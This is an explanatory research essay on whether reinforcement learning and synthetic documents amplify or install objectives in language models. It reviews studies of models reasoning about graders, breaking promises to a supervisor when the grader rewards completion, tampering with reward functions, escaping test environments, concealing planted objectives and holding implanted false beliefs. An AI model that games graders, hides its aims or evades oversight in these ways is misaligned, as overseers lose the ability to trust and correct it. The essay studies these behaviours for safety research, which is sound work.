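The prompt explains part of the difference, but the reward for the Nerdy style also favoured mentions of creatures. OpenAI compared responses to the same tasks during reinforcement learning and found that responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher on this reward in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

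The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they would also roughly triple from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could then have strengthened the habit of mentioning goblins. Some playful responses contained a goblin, the reward made such responses more common, and developers reused some of the model's responses as SFT data. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

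OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the reward, which would be the direct test. Still, the timing, the scores and the spread all support the same conclusion.

The increased use of the word "goblin" is itself amplification. Any base model trained on fantasy novels can write about goblins, and reinforcement learning could reward only the mentions that appeared in rollouts. But increases can compound. A 175% rise multiplies a rate by 2.75, so five such rises in a row would multiply it by about 157. A phrase that appeared once in a million responses would then appear about once in 6,400. Reusing responses as SFT data also lets a new model learn the habit, even if its base model would hardly ever produce it.

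Post-training gave the assistant a disposition to mention goblins when discussing subjects such as software, by making an existing kind of sentence more common in places where it had been rare. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model also acquired the objective of mentioning goblins. A model with that objective would find other ways to bring them up when its usual metaphors were unavailable.

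### Learning to think about the grader

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported a more worrying change in OpenAI's reasoning model o3. During training, its responses increasingly mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported that the share of its responses that did so on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests. This stage of training included no alignment environments.

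They found a similar increase, this time on both kinds of test, in a broader habit they call metagaming: reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. In one test, the proportion of responses with metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the increase. Later reinforcement learning runs at OpenAI showed the same trend.

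Safety training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the fall in the first test means the model's motives improved or that it stopped writing them down. A critic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* doubts that the published transcripts contain metagaming.

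At a rate of 2%, one response in 50 would contain a remark about being tested on average, so the increase in these remarks is amplification relative to the start of the run. The remarks alone don't show whether the model had come to care about the grader's verdict, which is the larger question, because a model can mention a test and then behave exactly as it would have anyway.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing what the model believed. They used SDF to train two copies of the same o3 checkpoint on documents that described OpenAI's preferences differently. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing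 tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A test involving falsified reports gave a similar result. The team also tested neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, where the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. On average over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more as training progressed. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities. This makes it unlikely that the increase came simply from later checkpoints being better at absorbing documents.

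The trend was weaker in some tests than in others, and all the checkpoints came from one training run. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models they had trained to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests a model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly.

This is still better evidence of an objective than the goblins or the blackmail. The late checkpoint kept or broke its promise depending on which it predicted the grader would reward, so the same expected outcome, reward, led to opposite actions. Højmark and colleagues note that their method can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

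It is harder to say whether training created this objective. The early checkpoint already leaned slightly towards the grader, and pretraining text contains plenty of examples of people writing whatever will please an examiner, so the later change could be amplification. But that checkpoint was not the base model, and the published results don't include a base model for comparison. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found no sign of the villainous persona that appears in models trained on bad advice, so that persona doesn't explain this case.

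Other models show the same concern with grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that misconduct by a group of OpenAI's agents had centred on understanding how a scorer worked.

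### Open problems in mathematics

The most striking reports about capabilities concern mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved open problems. If nobody had found a solution before, the model can't have memorised one in pretraining, a possibility that weakens many results on older benchmarks.

But even if a published proof is new to mathematicians, it doesn't show whether the base model could already have found it. The base model might produce the same solution once in a few hundred attempts, in which case post-training only made the model more reliable. Or post-training might have made a practically impossible solution possible, as it did in some of the experiments with invented tasks.

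Comparing Astra with an earlier model doesn't settle the question either, because the two may differ in pretraining as well as post-training. To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would have to give Astra's base model the same problems and tools, allow it many attempts, and repeat the test after each stage of post-training. Outsiders can't do this while OpenAI keeps the base model private.

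Even OpenAI would struggle to show that a base model can't solve the hardest problems. Ruling out a success rate of one in a billion, at the usual 95% level, takes about 3 billion attempts without a success. If each attempt ran to 50,000 tokens, the total would be 150 trillion tokens, about 25 times as much text as the Allen Institute used to pretrain Olmo 3. A test that needs less compute would be to give the base model the opening of a finished proof, measure how often it completes the rest, and shorten the opening until the model fails. This would at least show which steps the base model can't supply.

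## Attempts to plant an objective the model did not have

The experiments on o3 left open whether reinforcement learning had created the model's concern with its grader or strengthened one it already had. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by choosing an objective, checking that the model doesn't already pursue it, and trying to train it in. A simple argument suggests that reinforcement learning could never instill an objective the model didn't already have.

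### The argument against installation

The argument applies the sampling limit to objectives:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model produces during training.
2. A model that lacks an objective never produces behaviour that serves it.
3. Reinforcement learning therefore can't give a model an objective it lacks.

The claim about what training strengthens is roughly right, although training on one problem can change behaviour on others. But a model's actions can serve an objective it does not have, because it may take them for another reason.

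Suppose a company rewards a tutoring assistant for the number of extra lessons that pupils book. At first, the assistant does not aim to increase bookings, but it sometimes suggests another lesson because a pupil is struggling with fractions. Some pupils book one, the assistant earns a reward, and training makes such suggestions more frequent. The rollouts included these suggestions from the beginning, even though the assistant did not have that objective.

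Researchers can also arrange for the behaviour to occur. When Anthropic trained a model to cheat on coding tasks in 2025, its researchers gave it hints about how to cheat, according to a passage quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The model could therefore have first cheated by following the hints, without having reward as an objective.

The reward doesn't determine which motive the model learns. If every pupil in the training data is struggling, the tutoring assistant earns the same reward whether it learns to suggest a lesson to struggling pupils, to suggest one to everybody, or to get as many bookings as it can. OpenAI compares this ambiguity to the case of a medical classifier that learns to recognise the hospital that took an X-ray instead of the signs of the disease.

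So reinforcement learning might still install an objective, but a developer who rewards the right behaviour can't be sure it will be the intended one. The argument doesn't apply to SFT or synthetic documents, because these can supply text that the model would never have written.

### Telling an objective from a set of habits

To find out what the tutoring assistant has learned, the company could let it choose the difficulty of the exercises. A habit of suggesting lessons would not by itself change those choices. An assistant that aims at bookings might pursue them in a new way, by setting harder exercises so that more pupils feel they need help.

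The company could also give the assistant a new task, such as writing reports to parents, and check whether the reports encourage parents to book more lessons. Or it could train the assistant further, penalising its usual suggestions. If the suggestions are only a habit, they should fade, but an assistant that aims at bookings might find another way to get them.

None of these tests is enough alone. A habit can survive further training because no example in that training triggers it, and a model can use a new means by coincidence. The evidence is stronger when one outcome explains the model's behaviour in several tests, and when the same model behaved differently before training.

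### Reward itself as the objective

A comment on *Physics of RL* argues that reinforcement learning on many kinds of task may favour one general motive over many separate habits. Suppose training covers 80 equally common kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn a reward in about one rollout in 80, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all of them. The general motive has this advantage only if what the model learns on one task carries over to the others.

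In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and in new simulated settings it took harmful actions that could raise its score, such as breaking out of its test environment and tampering with its own reward function. The checkpoint they started from never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

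The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. This selectivity is good evidence of an objective, because a general inclination to misbehave would have appeared in those tests too. The objective seems narrow, since Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model sought reward beyond the current episode or tried to preserve itself.

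It is less certain that training created this objective from nothing. As with o3, training may have strengthened a tendency to please graders that already existed but was too rare to show up in tests of the starting checkpoint.

### Three ways an objective can be absent

How much training has to add depends on why the model lacks the objective.

The model may lack the concept that the objective depends on. Suppose a shipping firm has an "amber rule", an unpublished policy on which cargoes to delay in bad weather. A model trained only on public text can't aim to follow this rule, although it may sometimes comply by accident. Further training has to teach the model the content of the rule as well as a tendency to follow it.

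A model may have a concept that doesn't affect its choices. For example, it may be able to explain what makes life better for hens, but give a farmer the cheapest cage design without mentioning the birds. Training it to act on the concept creates a new link between the concept and its choices. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that values common in pretraining text may be easier to teach, because the model only has to learn a pointer to something it already represents in detail.

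A model may also pursue an objective only in some personas. A base model can write a swindler who tries one scheme after another to get money, while the Assistant it simulates shows no interest in money. If training makes the Assistant more like the swindler, it amplifies a character the model could already write, and emergent misalignment may work this way.

A prompt can supply almost any goal, as in the Lisbon example, so the fair way to test for a goal in a base model is to check whether it produces characters with that goal at a practical rate when the prompt doesn't mention it. By this standard, greed is present in a base model, but a wish to fill the Lisbon office is not.

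### A model trained to exploit invented flaws

In the best-known attempt to plant an objective, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a Claude Haiku model to exploit flaws in the reward models used for RLHF. They then used the model to test methods for discovering hidden objectives, and published the work in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated it with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

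Both teams began with synthetic documents describing 52 "biases", features that reward models supposedly prefer or penalise for no good reason. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers had made these claims up, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining, though it already knew the general idea of a flawed grader.

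The researchers then trained the model to exploit the biases, but held out five by removing any training data where those five seemed to apply. Marks and colleagues used SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The Llama team used direct preference optimisation (DPO). They sampled six responses to each prompt, four of them with a system prompt saying that the assistant's goal was to maximise the reward model's score. They scored each response by how many biases it exploited, then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest.

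The argument against installing a new objective does not apply to this procedure. The system prompt supplied the goal, so the model acted on it before having any such goal of its own. Training on that behaviour then made it the default.

The Llama team tested the model with 100 prompts for each bias that gave it an obvious opportunity to exploit that bias, such as a request for an authentic hummus recipe, where it could add chocolate. Training made the model exploit both the biases it had practised and the five held-out ones more often. Suppose the chocolate bias was one of the five. Separate habits of adding unnecessary decimal places and recommending films would not explain why a model put chocolate in hummus, but the aim of getting a high score would, if the model also believed that reward models favour chocolate.

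The documents had described the held-out biases, so those biases were new only to the later training. The result also depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with SFT on the high-scoring responses, the model exploited the held-out biases less than it had after training on the documents alone.

They suggest that their filter missed some examples where a held-out bias could have applied but the response did not use it. SFT would teach the model to copy this omission. In DPO, both responses in a pair would usually omit the held-out bias, so the comparison would not penalise using it. If this is right, a few flaws in the data can determine whether a model learns the general objective or only the behaviours it was trained on.

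A harder test used biases that appeared in neither the documents nor the training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and asked a question about a different article. They then compared how often the model followed the preference when the article attributed it to a reward model and when it attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. The difference between these two rates grew by 11 percentage points during training in the original Haiku model. In Llama it grew only slightly, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

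This is the most direct evidence that the Haiku model had learned to pursue high scores in new ways. The 11-point change is modest, though, so the objective guided the model's behaviour only some of the time. The evidence for Llama comes mainly from the five held-out biases.

The Llama team also examined the trained model with a sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. One of its features was active when the model added a country's population, recommended a film or encouraged the user to vote, each of which exploits a different bias. It was also active on the documents that described the biases. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, including machine learning. Training seems to have given an existing feature a new role, linking behaviours that have nothing in common except the supposed reward. But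 the team did not test whether changing the feature changes the behaviour.

*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up on the released models, reports that some features associated with hiding the objective appeared only after training, while others reflected existing patterns that training had strengthened.

### Acting as described

Another possible explanation for these results is that the researchers gave the model descriptions of how AI systems like it behave, and it used an existing tendency to act as described. One published conversation is consistent with this. A user asks the Llama model about its odd way of stating probabilities. The model, not yet trained to conceal the objective, replies that this is a common trait of AI language models, caused by biases in the reward models used to train them.

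The rival reading fits some of the models in *AuditBench*, a later benchmark, even better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a wish to make users emotionally attached. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models.

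One method used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which an AI called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During testing, the system prompt identified the model as PRISM-4 but did not mention the behaviour. The model could have been playing a character from those documents, like the model that answered in German when prompted to be Pangolin.

All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. But the test scenarios were designed to bring out each behaviour, so the results are better evidence of dispositions than of objectives. One of the 14 behaviours, becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, hardly requires an objective. Seeking the user's attachment could require one, but to show this, researchers would have to check whether the model pursues attachment in ways its training never described.

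Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training a model on descriptions of cheating can change its behaviour without any demonstrations. They published this preliminary work in January 2025 as *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote one set of documents in which Claude is driven to maximise reward and often cheats, and another in which it never cheats. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. The table shows the results for the largest model in an internal series and for a separate Haiku base model.

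| Measure | Before the documents | After "often cheats" | After "never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Cheating, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The rate of cheating changed in the direction each set of documents described, which supports the rival reading. The model reasoned about reward more after training on either set, perhaps because some of the "never cheats" documents said that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward.

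However, the other method in AuditBench used no descriptions in its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the planted behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. This also instilled the behaviour, and the resulting models admitted it less readily than those trained on documents. A description is therefore not necessary. This is consistent with the persona theory, which would predict that a model can infer a character from demonstrations alone.

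Documents and demonstrations may affect a model differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by the value placed on affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a preference for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations generalised less well.

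The demonstrations were identical, so the difference in values must have come from the documents. This confirms that examples of good behaviour can fail to determine which motive a model learns, and that developers can use documents to influence it. Affordability and patriotism are familiar ideas, though, so the experiment shows only how training can make a known value guide a model's choices. It doesn't show how training could supply a value the model did not know. The tests also measured preferences and opinions, not whether the models would work towards an outcome.

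The combination also reduced misaligned actions when Li and colleagues tested two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models in scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Training on documents and then demonstrations lowered the rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, much more than either kind of training alone. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which reports similar work on Gemini 3 Flash, also found that the chat stage helped traits hold up in unfamiliar situations.

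Even if the rival reading is right, a model could still have an objective, and the reading would explain how the model came to have it. Someone who takes up a cause because their family expects it may still find new ways to pursue it. But an objective that depends on what a model believes about itself should be easier to remove. Researchers could test this by running the AuditBench models without the PRISM-4 prompt, or by training them on documents in which a newer PRISM-4 has stopped behaving that way.

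### How deeply documents implant a belief

If an objective depends on a belief, its strength depends partly on how firmly the model holds that belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how firmly a model holds an implanted fact by testing whether it applies the fact to related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

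In their main experiments, the researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents for each. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last. The trained models usually applied the false facts in such tasks, except for some of the most implausible ones.

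Most of the beliefs also survived direct challenge. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the false fact over four turns. Models with the fact only in their prompt often gave it up, whereas models trained on documents usually stuck to it and sometimes tried to convince the other model. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer thinking did not consistently weaken the beliefs.

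Training instilled implausible facts less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A model may therefore appear to hold a belief in one situation but not in another, and the same could be true of a planted objective.

To look for internal differences, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to separate the false ones from true statements. The probes detected most of the false facts but failed on the most plausible ones, including all the invented events from after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it.

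*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a later experiment that trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs held up less well over several turns of push-back than beliefs implanted by documents. A goal that depends on facts in the prompt may be similarly easy to argue away.

The invented biases in the hidden-objective experiments should be easy to implant as beliefs, because the documents attributed them to a recent study and they contradict little that a model would know about reward models. But believing that reward models favor chocolate doesn't give a model the objective of getting a high score. Slocum and colleagues note that they tested only isolated factual beliefs, not beliefs about what is good or what one should do, so their results suggest that the belief can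 be implanted but leave open whether the objective can be too.

### Whether planted behaviour lasts

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", an early experiment on whether safety training removes planted behaviour. They trained models to act maliciously only when a particular trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive SFT, RLHF and training on prompts designed to expose it. Training on those prompts sometimes made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they appeared safer than they were. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

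A behavior that survives further training is not enough to show that the model has an objective. The model may have learned only a fixed response to a trigger, which can persist if ordinary safety training contains nothing that activates it.

Behaviour learned from documents alone often fades. Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed nearly all of the extra deception and test tampering that their "often cheats" documents had caused. Milder effects, such as political flattery, survived in some versions but were much weaker.

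Another of their experiments suggests that the documents could still affect the models after the behaviour had faded. The researchers fine-tuned the models to be helpful, after which all of them showed very little reward-seeking. They then trained the models in a toy environment that rewarded cheating, and those that had read the "often cheats" documents ended up seeking reward much more than the others. The documents had apparently changed what the models learned from later rewards, and a test before that training would have missed this.

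OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger test, using documents about AI in general. The team trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another copy on the same number about AIs behaving badly. These two copies and an unmodified third then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on reasoning, with no safety training.

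On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three models still differed in the expected order. On most conversational tests, the two models trained on documents scored about the same, and on tests with tools, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that documents about failures may help the model recognise failures and learn better behaviour later.

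These negative results contrast with Anthropic's finding that versions of a smaller model that were better aligned before reinforcement learning remained so throughout it. Anthropic's training environments targeted harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's rewarded reasoning. Anthropic's documents also concerned Claude's principles and character, while OpenAI's were about various fictional AIs, and the model may not have taken them as descriptions of itself. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we don't yet know which of them matters.

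### Adding a direction instead of training

Researchers can also change a model's character without training, by adding a direction to its activations while it runs. They have done this with persona vectors for evil and sycophancy. The usual way to find such a direction is to compare activations on contrasting prompts, which requires the model to represent the trait already.

If the shipping firm tried this with its amber rule, using the prompts "Follow the amber rule" and "Ignore the amber rule", the difference might capture obedience or something about rules in general, but it would contain nothing about which cargoes to delay. Steering of this kind can make a known concept more influential or bring out an existing persona, but it can't add a concept the model lacks. Researchers can instead train a direction to produce chosen outputs, as Venhoff and colleagues did, but then the new information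 comes from the training data.

Steering can also make a model appear to have a trait without what normally goes with it. When AuditBench's investigators added a direction for honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they did not have. The investigators identified the planted behaviour in 22.3% of runs with this steering and 35.5% without it. A model steered towards ambition could similarly talk about power without trying to get it, so a steered objective needs the same tests as a trained one, to see whether the model pursues it by new means and in new settings.

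### Game-playing systems trained from nothing

Systems that learn games from random starting weights show that reward can create goal-directed behaviour. AlphaZero began by playing random chess moves but eventually learned to sacrifice pieces for a later attack, even in positions it had not encountered before. It had no persona to bring out and no text about winning to draw on, so it cannot be true in general that reward can only strengthen existing objectives.

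AlphaZero tries to win partly because of what its network learned and partly because its designers wrote a search procedure that looks several moves ahead and counts checkmate as a win. Systems that learned Atari video games from the screen image and the score, without such a search, are clearer examples of a learned objective.

The comparison with language models has other limits. A system that plays against itself avoids the sampling limit. Many Atari games give points for simple actions that happen by chance, but early systems of this kind earned almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring.

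A game also gives little opportunity to test for an objective beyond the game. A chess system can find new moves to win, but it can't bribe the referee or distract its opponent, so we can't tell whether it would try. If we changed the rules so that the player who is checkmated wins, the trained network would still favour moves that win ordinary chess. We can describe what it learned as the objective of winning chess, but all the evidence for this comes from positions on the board.

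The biggest difference is the starting point. A random network has no useful behaviour to reuse, so training has to build everything. A pretrained language model can already imitate people who please examiners, follow orders or compete for prizes. When one of these patterns earns a reward, training will tend to strengthen it before building anything new. This doesn't determine what happens later, once the existing patterns stop improving the reward.

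AlphaZero also had far more practice than the language models in most of these experiments. It played tens of millions of chess games against itself, whereas the long plateau in the Manufactoria experiment lasted about 346,000 attempts. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning and design tasks that give partial credit, language model training will become more like AlphaZero's in this respect, though it will still start from a network trained on human text.
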